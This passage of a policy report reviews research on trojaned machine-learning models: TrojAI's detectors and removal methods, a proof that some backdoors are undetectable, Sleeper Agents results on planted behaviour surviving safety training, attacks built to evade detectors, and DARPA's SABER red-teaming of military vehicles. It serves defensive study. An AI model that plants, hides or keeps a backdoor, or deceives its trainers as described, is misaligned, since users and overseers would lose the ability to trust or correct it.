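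A detector with a high ROC-AUC on these test sets can still raise many false alarms in practice, because half of the contest's models had trojans and trojaned models are presumably much rarer elsewhere. In the contest, a detector that caught 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones would be right in nine out of ten of its alarms. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every trojaned model it caught, and an agency would need a second way to check them.

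### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, one of TrojAI's two main approaches, examines the model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. It relies on the planted behaviour leaving a trace in them. A team from the University of California, San Diego, argued that when a trigger sends every kind of image to one label, the model has to associate a far wider range of features with that label than with the others. In many designs, the resulting trace is an unusually large sum of the last-layer weights leading to that label.

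The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley built a more general detector. It calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and measures of the layer's structure called singular values. A much smaller machine learning program then learns from the published models which combinations of these numbers are associated with a trojan. In most of the rounds for which Reese and colleagues give ICSI's times, the detector checked all the models in under an hour.

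This method needs many models already labelled as clean or trojaned, and they should resemble the one under suspicion. Its accuracy falls as models grow, because the change can be spread across more weights. Even a correct result is only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger, so a buyer who wanted to confront a supplier couldn't show the trigger as evidence.

### Working backwards to the trigger

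Trigger inversion, the other approach, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image model, the detector takes some clean pictures and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give all of them the same wrong label. If m marks the area the patch covers, p is the pattern on it and t is the label, a typical search is

min over m and p of the average of L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ‖m‖

The first term is small when the model gives the patched pictures label t. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. A patch that covers the whole picture can produce almost any label, so finding one is little evidence of a trojan. If one label needs only a tiny patch and every other label needs a large one, the model probably has a trojan.

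Running the full search for every label takes a long time. A team led by Purdue University developed K-Arm, which works on one label at a time and chooses the next according to how small its patch is and how fast the patch is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a label whose patch shrinks slowly at first. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods. Models that find several objects in a picture have many more possible searches. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, while the contest allowed ten minutes. Another Purdue method reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

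Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. It works best when the trigger is small and consistent. An attacker who knows about the method can also plan for it. Performers at Indiana University showed this with GRASP, a way of training trojans that evaded trigger inversion. GARD's evaluators had encountered the same problem with adaptive attacks on defences. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks and that its work on more advanced ones was limited.

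### Results by type of model

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in each round.

| Type of model | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86 to 0.93 over five rounds | 0.99 in one round |
| Object detection | 0.96, then 0.93 | 0.96, then 0.75 |
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as judging sentiment | 0.92 to 0.95 over five rounds | 0.97 in one round |
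| Agents trained by trial and error | 1.00 in both rounds | 1.00, then 0.95 |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.99, then 0.71 | 0.99, 0.99, then 0.72 |
| Large language models | 1.00 in one round | none listed |

The trigger-inversion column gives that method slightly too much credit. For agents trained by trial and error, SRI International's detector measured how each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger. In a simple game, a clean agent's calculations showed a strong aversion to lava squares, while a trojaned agent's did not.

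Weight analysis may sometimes have done so well because the published models closely resembled the hidden ones. This was true in the first of the two object detection rounds, which used two model designs and a single dataset. In the second, which had more variety, weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. An agency examining a model from an unknown supplier probably faces conditions closer to those of the second round.

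Neither approach did well in a February 2024 round that used models built to detect signs of hijacked computers in network traffic. The models treated the first 784 bytes of a connection as a small image. The testers put triggers in harmless traffic and left its labels correct. The best detectors ranked a trojaned model above a clean one only about seven times in ten.

### Perfect scores on language models

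TrojAI turned to large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023. In the April 2024 round, the testers trained models to produce a fixed response whenever a fixed phrase appeared in the prompt. Four teams achieved the maximum score of 1.0.

Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Training a model to repeat one sentence makes each word of that sentence a very strong predictor of the next. BAIT adds each word in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same sequence almost every time. If it does, an attacker probably planted that sequence. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while older methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61.

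The round had only 12 hidden models. If six had trojans, random guessing would produce a perfect ranking once in 924 tries, so luck doesn't explain four perfect scores. But the models were similar, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on different ones. The trojans were also unusually easy to find. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer", because those words appeared together so often in its training data.

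Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute then tried the four perfect detectors on models the testers had left out of the round because their triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Some scores dropped considerably, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might well accept a less reliable trojan, since it takes fewer poisoned examples to plant and the attacker may get many chances to use it. This test was also small, as only 12 models met its criteria. In an earlier round on question answering, switching to less reliable trojans lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so they aren't always harder to find.

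By October 2024 the testers were planting trojans that had no fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly, then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. BAIT's basic assumption, that the planted words predict one another, seems much less likely to hold for such trojans.

The same Carnegie Mellon group studied what happens inside a language model when a trojan activates. They recorded the list of numbers that each layer produces at the end of a prompt. For each layer, they averaged these lists over prompts that set off the trojan and subtracted the average over prompts that didn't. The resulting direction, v, serves as a linear probe. If a new prompt produces the list h at that layer, the dot product v·h indicates which group the prompt resembles.

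At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, though choosing that layer on the test data probably raises these figures somewhat. The signal usually appeared by about the fourth layer. It was clearer when the testers had trained the response to come straight after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). The experiment shows that a trojan can leave a readable signal inside a language model, but it doesn't give a buyer a way to find an unknown trojan, because the researchers had to know the trigger to build a probe.

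### Detectors that learned the round

Each round had its own kind of model and trigger, and teams adjusted their detectors to suit it. NIST measured the effect of this tailoring by taking detectors from three image rounds and testing each on models from the other two. A detector from the San Diego team, which worked with the chip designer Arm, did well in its own round but poorly in the others. Purdue's later detectors performed better across rounds. Moving between domains was harder, and a method for images needed substantial new work before it could handle text.

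Many detectors did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, which usually indicates overfitting. But they did about equally well on the two hidden groups. If teams had been learning the answers to the main hidden group through repeated submissions, their detectors would have done worse on the other group, so the sealed contest seems to have prevented this.

Reese and colleagues found that detectors were fairly robust to changes in a model's design but extremely sensitive to details of its training that a buyer often doesn't know, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Having several teams brought some benefit. In the two rounds where NIST compared combinations of detectors, a combination from different teams outperformed combinations from any single team.

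### Trojans that nobody planted

Some false alarms arose because models had learned misleading shortcuts from data nobody had tampered with, rather than from overfitting. If nearly all the cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, for example, it may rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a "natural trojan" when somebody could exploit it like a planted one. They imagine a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools in aerial photographs. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the model label the base a school.

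The Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. They tended to have received more adversarial training than the other clean models, though not in every round. If that pattern is real, adversarial training, which protects models against evasion attacks, may also make clean models harder to recognise as clean.

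The laboratory also tried to create triggers for image models after training, because a model that is hard to classify doesn't necessarily have a natural trojan. It designed small patches about the size of the planted triggers. Some patches for trojaned models were copies of the planted trigger. Once the researchers set these aside, no small patch worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses were a milder problem and hadn't distorted the contest's scores.

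That conclusion depends on the testers' decision to plant very reliable triggers. A trojan that worked 60 per cent of the time would fall in the same range as the natural ones, and a detector could hardly tell them apart by strength alone. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the model, because an enemy could exploit either, but it matters more to an agency that wants to know whether its supplier is hostile.

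### Getting rid of a trojan

Throwing away a suspect model is the simplest response, but a large one may be expensive to replace. TrojAI's teams tried three ways of keeping it:

- Sample rejection checks each input while the model is in use and refuses those that seem to contain a trigger.
- Input purification alters every input in the hope of destroying the trigger, for example by blurring images slightly.
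- Model correction changes the weights, by retraining the model or deleting parts that seem to serve only the trojan.

One form of model correction, called Selective Amnesia, can be used without knowing the trojan's trigger. It first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that the model forgets both its proper task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore the proper task.

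The programme scored these methods by "fidelity", which combines the reduction in the trigger's success rate, A, with the share of ordinary accuracy, C, that the model keeps:

fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × C after / C before

If a method cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so any loss of accuracy lowers the score. This is sensible because a cautious buyer would apply the method to many models that never had a trojan.

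On image models, SRI's method did best. It corrects a model's internal signals while the model runs, and it scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. But SRI had trained the method on 144 trojaned models from an earlier round, and a real defender would rarely have so many.

Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from the end of 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers in the treated models still worked 66 per cent of the time. NIST's sample program scored 0.45. One team reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on a general knowledge test with four possible answers to each question, the score expected from guessing.

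Further safety training isn't a dependable remedy either. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024), which describes language models with planted behaviour that survived standard safety training. Training the models against the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The final report concludes that complete removal is still unsolved, so a defender can weaken a trojan but can't be certain that it is gone.

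### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical detector can exist for some backdoors, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. TrojAI's failures might still just mean that the detectors weren't good enough yet. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants by slightly changing any input. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no one with a realistic amount of computing power can tell this model from an honestly trained one.

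Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor. But someone who can read the model's internals might notice the check.

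The second construction cannot be detected even by that inspection, but the proof covers only some simple types of model. For one of these types, training begins with drawing a large set of random numbers. The dishonest company draws them from a different distribution, which contains the backdoor but looks the same to anyone without the key. Even with the weights and all the training data, the customer could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

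The theorem rules out a universal scanner, a program that could reliably certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Detectors can still find the backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary data poisoning, and TrojAI's often did. The second proof doesn't extend to the large language models that agencies now want to use, though that isn't evidence that those models are safe. A customer could defeat the second construction by making the company use random numbers that the company couldn't choose. This requires some control over the training, which TrojAI assumed the customer didn't have.

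In principle, a defender can also remove backdoors without detecting them, by treating every model as suspect. Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence for removal and as an influence on the programme's later emphasis. Their reading is somewhat hopeful, since the paper also describes backdoors that survive further training by the usual method.

### Large language models and newer research

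The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. TrojAI produced little direct evidence on this, as only 194 of its 19,264 models (about 1 per cent) were large language models. These had up to nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list frontier models with more than seven billion among the gaps in their work. They also left out speech models, advanced reasoning models and agents. The programme had mixed success on small language models with simple trojans, so the warning about larger ones rests mainly on research by others and on extrapolation.

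Some newer attacks would be hard for TrojAI's detectors to catch. In *Concept-ROT* (2025), Grimes, Christiani, Shriver and colleagues edited a model's weights directly so that a subject, such as computer science, acted as the trigger, which leaves no fixed phrase for a detector to reconstruct. An ordinary user could also set off such a trojan by accident, which might help expose it.

Several recent defences examine the model as it runs instead of scanning it beforehand. Chain-of-Scrutiny (2025) asks a language model to write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, because a trojan is thought to link trigger to response without the steps in between. Fan and Li's PeerGuard (2025) has a group of agents check one another's reasoning in the same way. Neither needs access to the weights, so a customer who only rents a model could use either. But both work only if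 the trojaned model's written reasoning fails to support its answer. Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour was especially persistent in models they had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

TrojAI's late work included a detection method for the situation most buyers are in, where they have just one suspect model and no labelled examples. The method trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then statistically compares their weights with the original's. Reese and colleagues rank it among the most successful methods for this situation.

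### The power-outage scenario

Reese and colleagues warn in their conclusions that a trojan in a system used for energy production "could cause catastrophic power outages" if nobody finds it before an attacker activates it. They give this warning in a single sentence and don't estimate how likely such an outage is or describe the power system involved.

For the outage to happen, the operator must let a model control something important, with no working fallback. The attacker must get a trojan into that model, and the trojan must survive any retraining. Then the attacker has to deliver the trigger. At a power station, the model's inputs are probably sensor readings and market data, so the attacker would need to tamper with those, and someone who can do that may have simpler ways to cause damage. The scenario is more plausible if the trigger is a natural event the attacker can wait for, such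 as an unusually cold evening with high demand.

None of the 27 sets of TrojAI models that Reese and colleagues list involves running a power grid. The closest are probably the agents that learned by trial and error to cross a simple game board without touching lava. Detectors did extremely well on those agents, and a model that controls one piece of equipment might be similarly small. But the teams had more than 200 labelled examples of the lava agents to learn from, and a utility that buys one control system would have none.

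Reese and colleagues also report that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, although the detectors' weaknesses limit how much it proves. The attacks found in such collections are cruder, such as model files that run malicious code when opened.

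The scenario is a reason to fund research on whether trojans in control systems are a serious danger, and that research would have to test models of the kind that utilities might use. It is a weaker reason to fund better scanners in general, because an operator can already prevent much of the harm by limiting what the model may do. The final report recommends several layers of protection, including records of where a model came from and monitoring during use.

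The case for the programme is stronger when it rests on the intelligence agencies' own needs. IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) justifies the programme by the growing use of AI in intelligence work, where a hostile state has an obvious motive to plant a backdoor and the trigger might be as simple as a patch on a uniform. Even there, it is hard to tell how much difference TrojAI has made, because the final report's chapter on commercial and government impact doesn't name an agency that checks its models with a TrojAI detector.

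## DARPA's SABER programme and tests on military vehicles

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme pays companies to help attack self-driving military vehicles and drones in field exercises. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages it, opened it to bidders in March 2025, a year after DARPA handed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's testers. By early December 2026 at least three companies had contracts, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

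### Attacks that had worked only in laboratories

According to DARPA's web page for its SABER programme, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to military systems that use it "remain largely unknown".

Bastian explains in the solicitation why laboratory results may be misleading. Researchers usually give themselves the model's parameters and feed the altered image straight into the model. An enemy would first have to obtain the parameters, and a printed pattern lying in a field would have to work in glare, in bad weather and from changing angles as the vehicle moves. Bastian therefore treats the published results as an upper limit on what such attacks could do in practice.

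That is reasonable for a single attack repeated in worse conditions, but an enemy can also combine methods, for example by breaking into a computer to learn what pattern to print. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says nobody has fully explored such combinations. The real risk could be higher or lower than in the laboratory figures.

As early as 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems "has only just begun". Seven years later, in slides for bidders, Bastian set out the Pentagon's established steps for testing a system's cybersecurity and reported that there was no working equivalent for AI. The military lacked adequate tools and procedures for testing AI security, a place to hold the tests, and guidelines for certifying testers.

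### A standing red team

SABER is meant to produce a red team that other parts of the government can copy, along with its toolkit. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the first public notice of SABER, says the toolkit should also equip future red teams in the "broader U.S. Government". TrojAI's final report also called for dedicated AI red teams. Bastian's slides describe an end state in which a software agent receives information about a system and recommends which attacks to try on it.

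Few people have all the skills this work needs. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government red-team exercises at AI companies, notes that teams skilled at breaking into computers typically know little about attacks on models, while machine learning specialists may never have worked the way state hackers do. SABER puts both kinds of specialist in one team. Several companies develop attack tools, and another combines them into the toolkit. A government team drawn from national laboratories, research centres and the military uses the tools in the exercises. The "blue teams" who built the vehicles supply them for testing.

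The tools fall into four broad groups: physical objects placed around the vehicle, attacks calculated from the model, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare (here, interfering with the signals that sensors receive).

### Eight weeks in the field

Bastian planned two nine-month exercises, each with a week-long experiment in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, the red team would try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crossed rough terrain. In the second, it would try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The ground vehicle would probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The drones would probably have only cameras and thermal sensors.

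The solicitation limits the tests to models that interpret data, such as those that recognise obstacles, and excludes models that generate text or images. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that companies were focusing on language models and neglecting the older kind of machine learning used on the battlefield.

The red team doesn't start with passwords or a copy of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare four levels of information: full ("white-box") access, partial ("gray-box") access, query-only ("black-box") access, and "hidden-box". DARPA doesn't define "hidden-box", but researchers generally use the term for an attacker who can't even query the model.

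The comparison could be the most useful part of the programme. If an attack works only at the white-box level, the Army can protect the vehicle largely by guarding the model file. But if it works almost as well at the hidden-box level, the Army needs a better model or an additional sensor instead.

SABER tests data poisoning more realistically than TrojAI, whose testers planted the trojans themselves. When a bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain its model on poisoned data, DARPA replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily". The attackers may have to get their data into the training process without the engineers noticing.

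Bastian chose a ground vehicle and a drone because they differ in viewpoint, movement and sensors. He infers in his slides that methods which work on both should also work on new systems. Two kinds of vehicle are weak evidence for that, and detectors built for one round of TrojAI often did much worse in other rounds.

### A score that rewards cheap attacks

SABER measures its red team by a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

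ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights, θ, add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the setting. The first experiment uses only existing tools and gives a baseline. The targets for the next three experiments are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above that baseline.

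Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 miles an hour to 16, so that P is 0.8, and that T and C are both 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54, and the final target is about 2.15. The team could reach the target by cutting the time and cost of the same attack to about a quarter, without slowing the vehicle any further. Rewarding such cuts makes some sense, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is quick and inexpensive.

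But under this formula, a team can also score well by doing nothing. With no attack, P is 1 and T and C are 0, so the score is 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is 30 per cent above the baseline and comfortably beats the target for the third experiment. To prevent this in the example, DARPA would have to give P a weight above about 0.71. It planned to settle the scaling after the baseline tests and has not published the weights.

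Average speed is also a narrow measure of harm, because an attack that made a vehicle fail to detect a person in its path might not slow the vehicle.

Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than a team without them. Even a real improvement by the ninth month would be hard to interpret, though, because the attackers will have had three earlier chances to study the vehicle, and practice could account for some of the gain. A second team with equal practice and only the old tools would separate the two effects, but the solicitation doesn't provide for one.

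### What changed after GARD

GARD's teams worked on public datasets and could not use military systems or data, whereas SABER tests systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. A commander should therefore learn more about a particular vehicle from SABER's results than from any GARD score. The results will be less useful to science, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a vehicle they can't obtain, and a week of field tests allows far fewer trials than a computer can run on photographs.

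SABER also differs from GARD in funding attacks rather than defences. DARPA told GARD's teams not to invent attacks, and it told SABER's bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the blue teams, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope, so repairs will need other funding. GARD's results partly justify the change, because after four years of work on defences, nobody knew how much the attacks mattered outside the laboratory.

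SABER allows the computer intrusion that GARD excluded. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticised tests that look for flaws in a model but overlook the system around it. Bastian's slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the model file.

However, an intrusion counts only if it works through the AI. The red team may break into a computer and alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps SABER from becoming an ordinary cybersecurity test, but it also means the programme can't establish whether an enemy would attack the model when the steering might be easier to reach. The case for treating flawed models as a national danger depends partly on how those two routes compare.

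### Contracts, dates and the Fort Knox test

DARPA extended the deadline for proposals by four weeks, to 3 June 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). The agency received 51 bids. The contract database HigherGov lists two-year contracts starting on 1 February 2026 for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4.7 million (HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026)), and BAE Systems, worth up to $3.9 million (HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026)). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a third contract, for $4 million, in May. Kitware leads work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

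The three contracts come to about $12.6 million. That isn't SABER's full cost, because it leaves out the government team and any other contracts.

Some of the publicity about this work is misleading. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes a contract under which BAE will develop ways to attack AI in order to assess it. These methods could also be used in war. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope", and it listed US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, among the intended users. SABER is therefore partly research on weapons against other countries' AI, although its stated purpose is to protect American systems.

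DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the contracts began about three months later. If it kept to the intervals in the solicitation, the first three ground experiments took place around June, August and November 2026, and the fourth is due in February 2027. The drone experiments would run from March to November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have confirmed any of these dates or named the exact vehicles. It also has not published a score or a finding about whether any attack worked.

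A DARPA test that did get press coverage had a different purpose. On 15 October 2026, four self-driving ground vehicles took part in an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) covers the exercise, but the fullest description is in Chinese, in 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026) ("Pentagon tests human-machine combat vehicles"). An operator who had received satellite images of a simulated threat sent the vehicles to investigate. The lead vehicle found a possible target by itself and stopped. Two others moved up to cover it, and a human then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. DARPA planned further tests in December to get soldiers' opinions.

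The article mentions no attempt to deceive the vehicles, so the exercise is evidence of what they can do when nobody interferes. The exercise also involved a coordinated group, whereas DARPA told SABER's bidders to assume that each vehicle would operate independently. An attack that misled the lead vehicle might misdirect the others, and SABER's planned experiments may not cover this possibility.

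The armed forces are buying autonomous vehicles before SABER's results are available. In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). The contract was worth nearly $20 million, more than the three known SABER contracts combined.

### Who should see the results

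Everyone who attends a SABER exercise needs at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. DARPA sent the programme's security classification guide only to eligible bidders who asked for it, so the public can't tell what kinds of findings the programme will keep secret.

There is a good argument for keeping the details secret. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw quickly with an update, but fixing a weakness in a model may require new training data and another round of field tests, and the fix may not fully work. Until the weakness is fixed, a published attack would help an enemy against every vehicle that uses the model, and perhaps against others, since attacks often transfer between models. If the Pentagon wants to use the same methods on enemy drones, publication would also give the enemy a chance to prepare.

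Secrecy hurts people outside the military. A port with self-driving trucks or a power company that inspects its lines with drones may use similar cameras and models, but neither can learn from a test it never hears about. The toolkit is meant for government red teams, and in 2025 infrastructure companies lost their legal framework for confidential talks with the government. Secrecy also hurts the military, because outside researchers can't point out a badly designed test. Readers can find the flaw in SABER's scoring formula only because DARPA published the formula.

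Some kinds of openness carry little risk. The Pentagon funded *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon paper on how AI red-teaming grew out of cybersecurity red-teaming, and cleared it for unlimited release. NIST supports competitions in which people attack real models, and values the results for improving later tests. Congress's auditors can also criticise military AI in public. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes one such audit, published in October.

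DARPA could publish more without naming a vehicle or explaining an attack. The baseline experiments use only existing tools, many of which an enemy can presumably get already. Once the blue team has had time to respond, DARPA could briefly state whether those tools had any effect on a moving vehicle. This would begin to answer the question that DARPA gave as its reason for starting SABER. Publishing the comparison between levels of information would help other operators decide whether to spend their money on guarding their models or on replacing them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for general findings like these than for the weaknesses of a particular vehicle.

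## Britain's public spending on AI security

British ministers also describe AI security as a matter of protecting critical infrastructure, but they have mostly given the work to civilian bodies and an intelligence agency. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, has a supporting role. Most of the money goes to protecting the country from people who use AI against it, or to using AI in that protection, and a much smaller amount can be clearly tied to protecting models from attack.

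### The National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. The NCSC opened in 2016 to advise companies and public bodies on protecting their computers and to help them during serious attacks. The intelligence agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 share a single published budget, and the government doesn't normally publish the NCSC's part of it.

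The *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) gives an argument for basing this work in an intelligence agency: the government has classified threat intelligence that industry can't reproduce, while companies have the speed and the engineers. This intelligence might reveal that a hostile group plans to corrupt a dataset, but it won't show an engineer how to find a trojan in a model.

The NCSC studies how attackers will use AI and how developers can build AI systems securely. Companies don't have to follow its guidance. It published principles for machine learning security in 2022, and in November 2023 it led the writing of guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In December 2025 it warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. It advised them to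 limit the damage a successful attack can do.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the British body closest in purpose to the American programmes. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to contribute more. LASR is a partnership with no single parent department, and its members include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford University and Queen's University Belfast.

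LASR's researchers study how attackers could exploit AI systems and how AI changes cyberattack and defence, so even this small budget covers more than machine learning security. LASR has no equivalent of TrojAI's public leaderboard.

Britain also has a civilian agency modelled on DARPA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million and aimed to provide mathematical guarantees for AI in systems such as power grids. Such guarantees could eventually help an operator trust a model, but the programme was mainly about safe behaviour in general, which includes resisting attackers.

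### From "safety" to "security"

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government has since reorganised its departments, and in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new work for the institute through the Cabinet Office.

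In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. "Security" in the new name therefore refers to protecting the country from people who misuse models. This overlaps with machine learning security when an attacker has to defeat a model's safeguards to misuse it.

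AISI's researchers study how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, how easily a user can get past its safeguards, and whether it might escape its operators' control. Of these, only the work on safeguards is clearly machine learning security. The institute has also studied poisoning of training data. In October 2025, it reported with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it had trained on more than 20 times as much data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant.

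The institute pays outside researchers through three main schemes:

- Systemic Safety Grants, announced in 2024 with £8.5 million, study risks that arise when AI enters wider systems such as healthcare and energy. The first round offered up to £200,000 each for about 20 projects.
- The Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million, also gives up to £200,000 a project, for work that includes safeguards against misuse.
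- The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, funds research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

More than half of this money went to alignment, which concerns a model's own behaviour and doesn't require an attacker.

AISI has much more money than LASR. Then-chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is £80 million a year if spread over the three years for which the review set day-to-day budgets. The extra £120 million in the October 2026 package is about $160 million, nearly 13 times the combined value of SABER's three known contracts.

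In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) justified spending on state expertise by comparing it to factory inspection. Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little, he argued, because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. The factory inspectors could legally enter a mill, but AISI has relied on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

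### The measures of 12 October 2026

Narayan gave that speech on the day the government announced its new plans for AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covers essential services, incident reporting, AI agents and greater use of AI to find flaws in government computers.

The plans for essential services depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. The bill would update the 2018 rules for operators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours.

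In October ministers promised to "explore strengthening" the bill and the wider regime against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described the plan as amendments to the bill, but the Cabinet Office's wording commits ministers to less and leaves the details for discussion with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators.

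Ministers also want to find a way for organisations to identify and report near misses, which could matter a great deal for trojans. Suppose a water company finds a trojan in the model that adjusts its pumps, before anybody has used the trigger. A rule that covered only interruptions would not require a report, because no customer has lost water. But other companies might be running the same model, and a prompt warning could let them replace it in time. The bill as introduced already extends reporting to some events that could have harmed a service but didn't, so ministers may need to clarify how this applies to models more than they need to create a new duty.

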